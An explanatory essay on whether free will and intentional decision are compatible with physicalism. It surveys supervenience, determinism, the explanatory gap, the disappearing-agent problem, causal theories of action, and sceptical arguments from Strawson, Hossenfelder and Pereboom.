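# Physicalism and free will: can intention and decision emerge from microphysics?

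## What physicalism says and what free will would need

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or follows wholly from the physical. Free will is the kind of control over their own actions that people normally take themselves to have when they make decisions. Whether the two are compatible is an old question. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that human souls consist of atoms and that atoms occasionally swerve slightly from their paths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), readers have often taken the swerve as an attempt to make room for free choice, though scholars dispute this and nobody knows how Epicurus thought it would work.

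A small decision illustrates the difficulty. Ruth is visiting a friend, who offers her tea or coffee. She prefers coffee, but it is five in the afternoon, she has already had two cups and a third would keep her awake, so she asks for tea. By everyday standards, these reasons completely explain her choice. Her friend could challenge her reasoning by pointing out that the coffee is decaffeinated, and Ruth might then change her mind.

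The same few seconds also have a physical description. Sound waves reached Ruth's ears, charged atoms crossed the membranes of nerve cells in her brain, some cells fired and others did not, and muscles in her chest and throat pushed out air in the shape of the word "tea". At a finer level of detail, there are only electrons and nuclei, or the quantum fields that physicists treat as more basic, passing from one state to the next. Microphysics describes the world at this level, in terms of particles or quantum fields and the laws they obey. Those laws contain no terms for tea, tiredness or wanting to sleep. If they still cover every movement of Ruth's throat, it is unclear how her reasons could have made any difference.

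### How the mental could depend on the physical

Physicalists accept that friends, kitchens and preferences exist, and hold that they supervene on the physical. This means that there can be no difference at a higher level, such as the mental, without some difference at the physical level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* introduces the idea with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, so two pictures with their dots in the same places cannot differ in symmetry. Likewise, if physicalists are right, no world could match ours particle for particle and yet contain a Ruth who had decided on coffee.

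The dependence runs only one way, because different physical states can underlie the same mental state. Many arrangements of dots make a symmetrical picture, and many patterns of firing cells could presumably make up a decision to have tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a headache. Even a fairly specific sort of headache is consistent with different precise brain states, and perhaps with states of very different bodies in other species. This is called multiple realisation, and it is a problem for physicalists who want to identify each kind of mental state with one kind of physical state, but not for those who require only supervenience.

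Most philosophers now treat supervenience as the minimum a physicalist must believe and look for something stronger, because a dualist could accept it too. A dualist could hold that thoughts are not physical but accompany certain brain states as a matter of strict necessity. Even this minimum causes trouble for free will, because it ties Ruth's decision to her particles, whatever else may be true of thoughts.

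### Determinism, chance and causal closure

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. People often confuse it with predictability or fate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes them. A deterministic world may still be too complicated or chaotic for anyone in it to forecast. Fatalists think that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas in a deterministic world what Ruth's friend pours still depends on what Ruth asks for.

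The same entry gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts. He is a bit thirsty, the game is on and he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one. These look like good reasons for getting a beer, and they don't seem to threaten his freedom. But if determinism is true, Ted's getting the beer is also entailed by the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature, neither of which is among his reasons. They entail it only by entailing the complete physical state of the world on that day. So determinism among particles extends to decisions only if the particles fix the decisions, which is the claim physicalism adds.

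Physics has not settled whether determinism is true. Popular accounts have it that quantum mechanics refuted it, since the theory gives only a probability that a radium atom will decay within a given time. But the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of the theory, describes a perfectly deterministic process, and chance comes in only if something interrupts it. On the once-standard interpretation measurement does this, by making a system "collapse" at random into one of its possible states. On the many-worlds interpretation nothing does. David Bohm's theory of 1952, which gives every particle a definite position at all times, is deterministic as well, and it makes the same predictions as the version with collapse. (It does not yet offer a full rival to the quantum field theories of modern particle physics.)

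Suppose that the collapse is real and determinism is false. Then Ruth's choice did not follow from the state of the world in 1900. But if she chose tea because of the way an electron in one of her nerve cells happened to go, and the earlier physical state set only the odds, the choice seems no more hers than it would be under determinism. A little indeterminism elsewhere does not help either. The entry on determinism imagines a world in which particles pop into existence unpredictably, but only once in a thousand years within a region a thousand light-years in radius. Determinism is strictly false there, yet anyone who worried about freedom before would have the same reason to worry.

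Causal closure is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has either a sufficient physical cause or physical causes that fix its chance. It can be true even if determinism is false. It restricts only the causes of physical events, so, as *Varieties of Causal Closure* points out, a physical event such as a punch in the gut could still have a non-physical effect. The success of physics supports closure, but extending that success to every physical event is a philosophical generalisation, and how good the evidence for it is inside the brain is a separate question. Supervenience and physicalism are even further removed from anything a physicist could measure.

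The best-known argument for physicalism nevertheless begins with closure, here the premise that whenever something causes a physical event, at least one of its causes is physical. The second premise is that the mind affects the body, as when wanting to raise an arm makes the arm go up. The third is that one event does not have two independent causes, apart from odd cases such as a firing squad in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot. The conclusion is that mental events must supervene on physical ones. If the second premise is true, Ruth's wish for a night's sleep has effects in her throat. A physicalist who concludes that wishes and intentions do nothing therefore can't rely on this argument. They could still argue that the methods of natural science lead to a physicalist picture of the world, which the entry on physicalism presents as the more persuasive of the two arguments.

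### What free will would require

People who think that Ruth's choice was up to her may mean several things. At the least, they mean that she acted for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the usual understanding of this to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who held that to act for a reason is to have a goal and a view about how to reach it that together make sense of the action. If you turn on a light and alert a burglar you didn't suspect was there, you turned on the light intentionally but didn't intentionally alert anyone. On the theory that grew out of Davidson's work, the goal and the belief must also cause the action in the right way. If Ruth's wish for tea had made her so nervous that the word slipped out, the wish would have caused her to say it, but she would not have acted on the wish.

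Many would add that Ruth must also have been able to do otherwise. Hobbes, Locke and Hume understood this as a conditional, so that Ruth could have asked for coffee if she would have asked for it had she chosen it. Determinism doesn't threaten that kind of ability, but the condition is too easy to meet. The encyclopedia's article on free will describes Luke, whose fear of open spaces is so strong that he cannot even choose to go outside. It may well be true that he would go out if he chose to, yet he plainly lacks the freedom to go. A stricter account requires that the person could have chosen differently while everything up to the moment of choice stayed exactly the same. Luke fails this test, which is the right result, but if determinism is true, everyone else fails it too. Critics of the stricter account therefore think it is too demanding.

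The remaining requirement is that the person be the source of the act. *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* quotes a passage by the philosopher Robert Kane that includes both this idea and the ability to do otherwise. Many philosophers require both, though some think free will consists in only one of them. Sourcehood also has a weaker and a stronger form. The Stoic Chrysippus thought that everything people do has determining causes, but that an action is still up to you when it comes about through your own choice and your own view of the options. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, thought that the person must cause the choice, and that if anything else caused it, the deed belonged to that other thing.

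The main positions differ over how much of this free will requires. Compatibilists think that free will can exist even if determinism is true. They require that people act for reasons and that their choices come from them in something like Chrysippus's sense. If they also require the ability to do otherwise, they don't take it to mean that a person could choose differently after exactly the same past. They generally think that people meet these conditions much of the time. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) require the ability to choose differently after the same past, or require that people be the source of their choices in a way that no earlier state of the world could make them. They think that people meet this requirement, so they also think that determinism is false. Sceptics typically require as much as libertarians do but think that nobody has it. They need not be determinists,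 since chance may seem to give people no more control than determinism does.

These disputes matter largely because most of the literature ties free will to moral responsibility. Some philosophers define free will as the strongest kind of control that a person needs to deserve praise or blame. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those approached. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is none. On the mind, 51.9% favoured physicalism and 32.1% rejected it. Even if the philosophers who replied were not fully representative, many physicalists must believe in free will.

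### The explanatory gap

Even if supervenience holds and Ruth's particles fix everything about her, one could still ask why particles arranged that way should bring a mind with them. Joseph Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, gave this worry its usual name, the explanatory gap. The gap is the lack of an account that makes it intelligible why given physical facts bring some mental fact with them. Levine starts from an argument of Saul Kripke's. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, then it is necessarily so, just as heat is necessarily the motion of molecules. Yet both statements look as if they could have been false. For heat, one can explain this appearance away, since a person who imagines heat without moving molecules is really imagining something else that feels warm. That explanation fails for pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Kripke took this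 to count against the identity of pain with C-fibre firing. Levine concludes only that the identity, even if true, leaves something unexplained, and he says explicitly that this does not show materialism to be false.

*On Leaving Out What It's Like*, a later paper by Levine, works through the example of water, which shows the contrast most clearly. Molecules of H2O move at various speeds, and some fast ones near the surface escape the attraction of their neighbours. As the liquid gets hotter, its vapour pressure rises, and when this equals atmospheric pressure, large bubbles form and burst at the surface. Someone who understands this explanation in enough detail, and holds the rest of chemistry fixed, cannot conceive of H2O that fails to boil at 212°F at sea level.

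In the corresponding account of pain, a pin breaks the skin, nerve endings excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres trigger whatever pulls the hand away. Levine grants that this explains what pain does, but argues that it does not explain why pain feels as it does. However much neurology one adds, one can still imagine all of it happening with some other feeling or none. He traces the difference between water and pain to our concepts of them. We ordinarily think of water as whatever plays a certain causal role, so nothing is left to explain once chemists have found what plays it, whereas our concept of pain also includes the feeling. For the same reason, Levine thinks we could not tell whether creatures with hydraulic nervous systems, in which valves open where our C-fibres fire, had the feeling we have.

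One might reply that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that we already accept the value of the gravitational constant without explanation. Levine answers that unexplained facts of that sort belong in fundamental physics, and that it would be odd to find a new one in something that only highly organised systems have. He admits that he has no theory of when it is reasonable to demand further explanation, so his answer rests partly on that sense of oddity.

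Philosophers who believe in strong emergence think that a whole can have powers or laws that do not follow, even in principle, from those of its parts. These powers would include downward causation, in which a higher-level state such as a decision affects what its own microscopic parts do. Closure would then be false. Weak emergence is the more modest idea that higher-level things such as tornadoes are real and worth describing in their own terms, although the facts about them follow in principle from the microphysical facts. It is consistent with closure, and philosophers have defined it more precisely in several ways. Levine has moved towards strong emergence in later work, according to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*.

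The agency gap is an explanatory gap about acting and deciding rather than feeling, and the gap about pain does not establish it. Levine accepts that physical mechanisms can explain the causal role of a mental state, and a decision seems to consist mostly of its causal role. It responds to reasons, ends deliberation and sets the body moving. If that is all a decision is, physical mechanisms can explain it as they explain water. Someone who thinks that deciding leaves a gap, as pain does, has to find a part of our idea of deciding that no causal role captures. The likeliest candidate is sourcehood, the thought that Ruth herself settled on tea and that the settling did not merely go on inside her.

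## The argument that a world of particles contains no one who acts

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that when we think of the world objectively, we find nerve impulses, chemical reactions and the movements of bone and muscle. Ruth's request for tea is among them, but only as a series of events. Her doing it seems to have disappeared, and it becomes hard to keep thinking that she herself settled on tea. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation* (2004), quotes Nagel's claim that whatever anyone does belongs to a wider series of events "that no one 'does' but that happens".

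Nagel's worry does not depend on determinism. In the picture he describes, each event is caused by other events or states or has no cause, and an uncaused firing in Ruth's brain would be one more thing that happened to her. Nagel also extends the worry beyond free will to every movement that isn't involuntary, including those of a spider and the small movements that people make without noticing. He thinks it remains even if we add sensations, perceptions and feelings to the picture. Ruth's tiredness and the smell of the coffee would then be included, but only as further things that happen.

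Nagel claims that a certain conception of nature, if we follow it through, leads to the feeling that we are not agents. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent. Nagel does not conclude that nobody acts. He says he changes his mind about free will every time he thinks about it, and he believes that nobody has yet proposed a credible solution. Much of the later work has been about whether there is an argument behind the feeling that we are not agents.

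### The causal theory of action

Many philosophers would reply that Ruth's action was already on Nagel's list. On the standard causal theory of action, which grew out of Davidson's work, an action is a bodily movement that the person's mental states cause in the right way. In Michael Smith's version, which Hornsby (2004) discusses in *Agency and Actions*, those states are a desire for some end and a belief that moving one's body in a certain way will bring it about. Ruth wanted to sleep and believed that asking for tea would help, and this desire and belief caused her throat to move. When a tap on the knee makes a leg jerk, the jerk is not an action, because the person's desires play no part in causing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of action now think that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires, and include them among the causes too.

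The phrase "in the right way" is the hard part of the theory to define. Davidson worked through several attempts in a 1973 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In an example he credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, yet it is doubtful that he killed his victim intentionally. David Armstrong had proposed that the events must at least roughly follow the route the person had in mind, which would keep this case from counting as an intentional killing.

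It does not help when the chain goes wrong inside the person. Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They would make sense of letting go, and they caused his hands to open, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. One could require that they first cause a further want, to loosen his hold. Davidson replies that we would then have to ask how the further want caused his hands to open, and he despairs of spelling out the right kind of causation.

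He still thought that freedom to act is a causal power, and the two opinions are consistent. A climber who lets go may differ from one who loses his grip only in what caused his hands to open, even if nobody can define the difference. But the missing condition looks very much like the agent. People naturally say that the climber lost control of his hands, or that he didn't open them himself, and a causal theorist cannot use either phrase without bringing back the person whose role the theory was supposed to explain. Philosophers have since proposed various definitions, but such cases, called deviant causal chains, remain the most persistent difficulty for the theory.

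### Velleman and Hornsby

David Velleman, in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), accepts that the standard theory leaves something out and tries to supply it with more mental states and events of the same kind. He is concerned with people who are at odds with their own motives, such as an addict who injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist, or someone who says afterwards that it was their resentment speaking. In these cases a desire and a belief cause a movement in the ordinary way, but the person does not fully take part.

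Since people can disown any ordinary motive like this, Velleman looks for one that they can't disown. When someone weighs two motives and sides with one, she adds to its force. Velleman proposes that this added force comes from a desire to act in accordance with reasons. If Ruth stepped back from that desire and asked whether she had good reason to follow it, it would still be moving her. On Velleman's view, her taking part in the kitchen-table decision consisted in this desire adding its force to her wish to sleep.

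Alfred Mele objected that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. Velleman can answer that the desire only plays the agent's role. He has a harder time with Mele's other objection, that the addict does take part in what she does, though defectively, and so has reduced agency rather than none. If that is right, ordinary desires were already enough for action, and Velleman has given an account of acting especially well. Hornsby adds that Velleman has not answered Nagel, whose puzzle was about every action, not only the best ones.

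Hornsby agrees with Nagel that no agents are visible from outside, but she draws the opposite conclusion, that we should not try to account for action from outside. If no list of states and events could amount to someone's doing something, adding more of them to the list would not help.

One of Hornsby's arguments is about things that people do by not moving. Someone decides against a chocolate and leaves her arm where it is, and someone else lets the telephone ring. They do these things intentionally, but Hornsby thinks that their doing them is not an event. In another example, a woman spoils a show to get revenge on the producer, either by drugging the main performer or by failing to turn up. Her wish for revenge explains what she did equally well in both cases, so Hornsby thinks that it explains why *she* did it and not why a certain movement occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia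 of Philosophy, Randolph Clarke has replied that people who deliberately omit something usually have an intention not to do it, which can play a causal role, and that a theory of action need not cover omissions anyway. The examples show that not everything people do is a movement, but they don't show that when Ruth speaks, her speaking is more than a movement with the right causes.

Hornsby also uses a passage in which Hume, having learned from anatomy that the will acts on the limbs only through muscles, nerves and "animal spirits", which people of his time thought responsible for movement, inferred that we have the power to move only those spirits, not our limbs. Hornsby considers this plainly false, and thinks Hume was led to it because his account included only events and nobody who could raise an arm. In *Agency and Alienation* she imagines a woman called Jane, who receives a detailed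 account of the electrical and chemical processes behind an arm movement. The account never mentions the organism, and Jane could learn from it how the arm comes to rise without learning what it is for someone to raise it. The example is less damaging to physicalism than it looks, since physicalists have no reason to leave the organism out.

Hornsby's own view is meant to be common sense. A driver who slams on the brakes causes the car to stop. She does not cause her slamming on the brakes, because that is simply her doing something, so we needn't imagine her as an extra item that sets off a chain of nerve impulses. Hornsby similarly says of deviant chains that the right kind of causal connection is the kind there is when a person exercises her capacity to move, which the climber did not do. She admits that this is circular as a definition. A physicalist will also want to know how the driver's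 capacity is related to the physiology that explains every movement of her foot.

Johannes Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, reconstructs the dispute as an argument with two premises. Agents cause the results of their actions, and if an agent causes a result, no mental or physiological event causes it. Together these rule out the causal theory. On his reading, Hornsby starts from the agent and rules out the events, whereas Nagel and Velleman start from the physical causes and worry that these leave nothing for the agent to do. Anyone who thinks that agents and events can both be causes escapes the problem in either direction, as Alvin Goldman did in 1970. Hornsby may not need the exclusion at all, since she says that the driver stops the car and that her slamming on the brakes stops it too. (Derk Pereboom has used the name "disappearing agent" for a separate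 objection, against libertarians who rely on chance.)

### What the experience of acting can show

Much of this rests on an intuition that mere happenings could never add up to somebody's doing something. Hu (2024), in *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency*, quotes Markus Schlosser's complaint that defenders of this intuition have not produced any argument for it, and considers whether experience could provide one. When we raise an arm, it seems to us that we, rather than our wishes, raise it. Either this experience is accurate and the causal theory of action looks false, or we are under an illusion every time we act.

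Defenders of the theory compare the experience of acting to the feeling of warmth. Heat does not feel like moving molecules, but it does not feel like their absence either, so physicists could identify temperature with molecular motion without calling anyone's experience false. Martine Nida-Rümelin answers with the story of Alexa, who one day begins to feel that her wish for coffee and her beliefs about how to get it are moving her body, and finds this shocking and alien. Nida-Rümelin infers that ordinary experience must already include the impression that wishes and beliefs do not cause our movements, much as seeing something as round includes seeing it as not square.

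Hu replies that we do not experience the difference between a thing causing something and an event causing it. Someone who watches a ball break a window can say that the ball broke it or that the ball's flight broke it, and what they saw fits both descriptions. Nobody has had Alexa's experience either. The closest real case is flinching from pain, which does feel different from acting, but Hu thinks this has simpler explanations. Pain is more vivid than most beliefs and desires, and people who flinch have no sense of control.

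Hu suggests that the sense of control tracks how smoothly planning and movement are going. In a 2010 experiment by Dorit Wenke and colleagues, participants pressed a left or right key as an arrow directed, after another arrow had flashed up too briefly for them to notice. A colour appeared after each keypress. Participants reported more control over the colours that followed when the two arrows had pointed the same way, although they could not have predicted the colours from the arrows or their own actions alone. Ease of choosing therefore seems to contribute to the feeling of control, but it is only one component, and Hu leaves open whether such theories are adequate.

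Choosing can also seem to involve a self that stands apart from its desires and picks one. Hu doesn't recognise this description. When he imagines choosing between a philosophy doctorate and law school, he finds himself torn between them rather than looking on. He admits that one philosopher's introspection is weak evidence, but he also argues that a person detached from all her attitudes would have nothing on which to base a choice. People can instead step back from one desire with the help of other desires, as when a dieter reconsiders a chocolate bar because of its calories. Hu claims only that introspection does not refute the causal theory, not that the theory successfully accounts for the agent.

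### Three versions of the agency gap

Nagel's argument treats the agency gap as separate from the gap about consciousness, since he adds sensations and feelings to his picture and still finds no one acting. One can instead understand the two as the same gap. Decisions are often conscious, so if nobody can explain why brain activity comes with feeling, nobody can fully explain a conscious decision. On this view, an explanation of pain might also explain deciding.

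His argument requires a gap between events and someone who acts. The gap must be specific to agency, so that explaining consciousness would not close it. The evidence for such a gap is mostly the intuition that Schlosser complained about, and if Hu is right, the experience of acting supports that intuition less than one might expect.

There may also be a gap between reasons and causes. The late hour was a good reason for Ruth to refuse coffee, but the firing of a nerve cell is not a good or bad reason for anything. In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers argued that reasons cannot be causes, because the link between a reason and an action is logical and the link between cause and effect is not. Davidson replied that one event can have several descriptions. The cause of Ruth's request makes sense of it when we describe that cause as a wish to sleep, and the same cause may be an instance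 of a law when we describe it physically. Most philosophers now accept that reasons can be causes, but Davidson's reply does not explain what it takes for a cause to operate as a reason. The climber's want and belief were reasons for letting go and caused his hands to open, yet he did not let go for those reasons.

Being unable to explain something in physical terms does not prove that it is non-physical. Levine made this point about pain, and Davidson's position illustrates it for action. Davidson thought that no strict laws could connect mental descriptions with physical ones, so nobody could use such laws to derive Ruth's reasons from the state of her neurons. He also thought that every mental event that interacts with physical events is itself physical. Lewis's dot-matrix picture is a simpler case, since a list of the dots' positions settles whether the picture is symmetrical without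 mentioning symmetry.

The comparison with the picture supports physicalism less than it seems to. Anyone can work out from the list of dots that the picture is symmetrical, but nobody has yet worked out in the same way how events make up a person who acts. This doesn't refute physicalism, but physicalists still need to provide that explanation.

### The causal box

The physicist Sean Carroll has a short argument that puts pressure on people who accept the laws of physics but think that some part of the mind lies beyond them. He calls it the causal box argument and sets it out in *Consciousness and Downward Causation*, a 2016 post on his blog Preposterous Universe. In slightly different words, it runs:

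1. Physical particles obeying mindless equations cannot account for consciousness.
2. Human beings seem to consist of physical particles, even if not only of them.
3. As far as anyone knows, those particles obey mindless equations without exception.
4. Therefore, consciousness does not exist.

Carroll remarks that nobody believes the conclusion and that people typically deny one of the premises. He rejects the premise that particles cannot account for consciousness. People who accept it often do so because they can conceive of philosophical zombies, creatures that are physically just like us but have no experiences. Even a believer in souls could accept the premise about what people consist of, because it is worded cautiously. Carroll supports the premise about equations with the physics of the electron, which responds only to the fields at its exact location, whether it is in a nail, a brain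 or interstellar space. He allows that experiments could show otherwise, and says that this would be the greatest discovery in physics since quantum mechanics.

The argument isn't strictly valid as it stands. If people may consist partly of something other than particles, consciousness could exist alongside the particles without affecting them.

Carroll's argument is not about decisions. The parallel below is a construction for the sake of comparison, and neither he nor the other philosophers discussed so far put it forward:

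1. Physical particles obeying mindless equations cannot account for decisions.
2. Human beings seem to consist of physical particles, even if not only of them.
3. As far as anyone knows, those particles obey mindless equations without exception.
4. A decision makes a difference to how the body moves, and so to where its particles go.
5. Therefore, nobody decides anything.

The added premise closes the loophole. We can at least imagine a feeling that has no effects, but if nothing Ruth decided could affect what she said, it is hard to see what her deciding would have been. (The argument also requires that the decision is not a second cause of the movement alongside the particles, which is the issue in Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument.)

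The claim that particles cannot account for decisions is harder to defend than the same claim about consciousness, because a decision seems to consist mostly of its causal role. Anyone who makes the claim has to rely on the gap between events and a doer, or between causes and reasons, and has to show that closing the gap is impossible, not merely that nobody has done it.

The main positions avoid the conclusion about decisions in different ways:

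| Position | What its supporters deny |
|---|---|
| Weak emergence, including Carroll's view | That particles cannot account for decisions |
| Causal theories of action such as Velleman's | That particles cannot account for decisions |
| Libertarian views that rely on chance in the brain | Usually that particles cannot account for decisions, provided the equations leave more than one outcome open |
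| Strong emergence, and souls that act on the body | That the particles obey the equations without exception |
| Consciousness as fundamental | Usually that the particles are mindless, or that people consist of particles |
| Decisions as by-products of brain activity | That decisions make a difference to how the body moves |
| Hornsby's view | Most naturally, that a person can make a difference only as one more event among the particles |

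In *Agent Causation*, Timothy O'Connor defends the view that people are fundamental causes of what they do, or "not wholly moved movers", and argues that this is consistent with what we know about nature so far. That can be true only if our knowledge does not yet cover every event in the brain, or if the equations of physics do not determine all of those events.

None of these philosophers accepts that nobody decides anything. Nagel describes a feeling that leads toward this view, but he does not endorse the view. Hume came close to it when he denied that we can move our limbs, though Hornsby doubts that he meant it. Even philosophers who call free will an illusion generally accept that Ruth decided on tea. They deny that she had the kind of control that would make her deserve praise or blame for the decision.

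## The case that free will is an illusion

Nobody would praise or blame Ruth for asking for tea, so what the sceptics deny is easier to see in a choice with more at stake. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (1994) imagines a shopper going to buy a cake with their last ten-pound note. On the steps of the shop, someone is collecting for the charity Oxfam. The shopper stops, and it seems completely clear to them that what happens next is up to them.

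Sceptics deny that the shopper could deserve blame for walking past the collector, even if it is wrong to do so. They are denying basic desert, which means deserving blame simply for knowingly having done wrong, whether or not the blame serves a purpose such as deterrence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, all such sceptics think that nothing justifies basic desert or the practices that go with it, such as resentment and retributive punishment. The entry lists Spinoza, Schopenhauer and Nietzsche among them.

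### Determinism or chance

The sceptics' shortest argument comes from physics and doesn't involve moral desert. *The Free Will Function* (Hossenfelder, 2012) turns a loose idea of free will into two requirements. A free agent must be able to do something that does not inevitably follow from all the information available, even in principle, at any earlier time. The action must also not result from a fundamentally random process. Radioactive atoms decay at random, for example, and nobody thinks this gives them free will. If determinism is true, nobody meets the first requirement, and quantum events, if they are random, don't help anyone meet the second.

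Hossenfelder thinks that combining determinism with chance makes each harder to notice without adding any control. She gives a similar answer to people who say that free will emerges at a larger scale. If the laws at that scale follow from microphysics, they are just as deterministic as microphysics. If they don't, we can still ask whether they are deterministic or random.

Libertarians such as Robert Kane think the right combination would be enough. On his view, the shopper might be torn between duty and the cake and make an effort of will whose outcome is undetermined. Either outcome would express something the shopper wanted. Strawson asks why a person whose effort happens to succeed is not merely lucky. If the same shopper, making the same effort, could equally have walked into the shop, it is hard to see how they deserve credit for staying out.

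Hossenfelder's 2012 paper also contains an unusual way out. Suppose that the world is deterministic except at certain moments, t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, when an agent faces ten options numbered 0 to 9. She takes a transcendental number τ (a number like π, whose digits never settle into a repeating pattern) that is unknown to anyone watching. She writes τₙ for its nth digit after the decimal point and picks a very large N. The "free will function" is then

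F(tᵢ) = τ₍N−i₎

At the first decision the agent takes the option that matches digit N−1, at the second the option that matches digit N−2, and so on backwards through the number. The function determines the choices, and they aren't random because each digit has a definite value. But the past doesn't determine them, and no one could work out the next choice from a record of the agent's past choices or even from complete knowledge of the physical state of the universe.

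Hossenfelder says one could loosely identify the agent with this function, which would be uncaused and have the status of a law of nature. She does not think the function describes reality. It would also require a new kind of physics, since current theories use differential equations to calculate later states from earlier ones.

The function meets both requirements but gives Ruth very little. If option 4 is tea, she asks for tea because the next digit is a 4, and the late hour plays no part unless the digits happen to fit her reasons. She did not choose her number either. This suggests that escaping determinism and chance isn't enough for free will, and that people also want their choices to depend on their reasons and come from themselves.

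In *10 misconceptions about free will* (2014), a post on her blog Backreaction, Hossenfelder says there is no evidence that nature contains anything like her function. *Sabine Hossenfelder says we don't have free will* (2020), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, discusses her talk "You don't have free will, but don't worry". AlterNet's *Is free will 'compatible with what we know'* quotes her as saying that free will is incompatible with both determinism and indeterminism, and that the real world is a mixture of the two. She calls this position hard incompatibilism, a term from the philosopher Derk Pereboom.

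### Strawson's regress

Strawson thinks that nobody could be truly responsible for anything, whatever physicists discover. By true responsibility he means the kind that would make it at least intelligible that someone could justly suffer in hell, or enjoy heaven, for what they had done. One need not believe in either place to understand the idea, and he thinks that most people believe they have this kind of responsibility. His argument runs roughly as follows:

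1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including what they want and value.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how they are, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and brought it about.
4. They could make such a choice only in the light of preferences and values they already had.
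5. They would have to be truly responsible for those too, and so must have chosen them in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Suppose the shopper gives the ten pounds away because they are generous, and that they became generous by working at it for years. They worked at it because they already admired generous people, perhaps because of how their parents raised them. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. But how they try and how far they succeed depend on what they were already like, and in the end on heredity and early experience. Chance may also play a part, but nobody is responsible for that either.

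Strawson argues that appealing to a self that stands apart from its own desires and character would only restart the regress, since that self would also decide as it does because of the way it is, or partly by chance. The same argument applies to a soul and to Hossenfelder's function.

Compatibilists usually reject the second step. They think the shopper is responsible if the choice didn't result from a threat, compulsion or hypnotic command, however the shopper's character was formed. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, another essay, Strawson agrees that on these terms people are fully responsible in an important sense, but he denies that this is ultimate responsibility. In the 1994 paper he says that, as far as ultimate justice goes, punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for the colour of their hair.

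That comparison overlooks the fact that people can change what they do when given a reason, but cannot change their natural hair colour that way. Strawson could correctly reply that how well they respond to reasons is also a matter of luck. But it follows that they deserve nothing only if the second step is right, and he considers that step obvious. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense supports the requirement of self-creation in some places and contradicts it in others, and that this makes Strawson's argument unpersuasive.

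### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom tries to persuade people who don't find Strawson's second step obvious. He describes a man who meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility and yet, he thinks, is plainly not responsible. Caruso (2014), in a summary of Pereboom's book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, sets out the cases in full. Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for selfish reasons. The decision is in character, since Plum is often selfish, though he sometimes acts morally. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, and he could have resisted it. If he had expected worse consequences for himself, he would have decided against the murder. All of this is true in each of four cases, which differ only in what lies behind the decision:

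1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think the matter over. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that it will lead him to decide to kill White. Without it he would not have done so.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and as they intended, this now leads to the same decision.
3. Nobody programmed Plum, but his community trained him to reason in this way before he was old enough to prevent it or change it.
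4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature lead to the same decision.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case. It can't matter whether the neuroscientists acted seconds or decades earlier, so Plum is not responsible in the second case either. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between the second case and the third, or between the third and the fourth. He thinks the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in any of the four is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. If so, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything in the sense of basic desert.

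The first case has to be specified carefully, because if the button took over Plum's reasoning entirely, compatibilists could say that he wasn't acting at all. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, therefore compares the button to a bad smell or disappointing news, which can make people behave worse without taking away their agency. He supposes that selfishness can be measured in units. The neuroscientists work out that 15 units will make Plum decide to kill, and they supply exactly 15. Plum's selfishness was not irresistible, because if he had just heard that a journal had accepted his paper, it would have taken 16 units to produce the same decision.

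De Marco and Cyr's 2024 survey, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, divides replies to the argument into two groups. Some compatibilists look for a relevant difference between two of the cases. Buckareff, for example, argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that what happens in Plum when others manipulate him directly isn't an exercise of intentional agency. But a critic can usually construct a new case that meets whatever condition the compatibilist adds.

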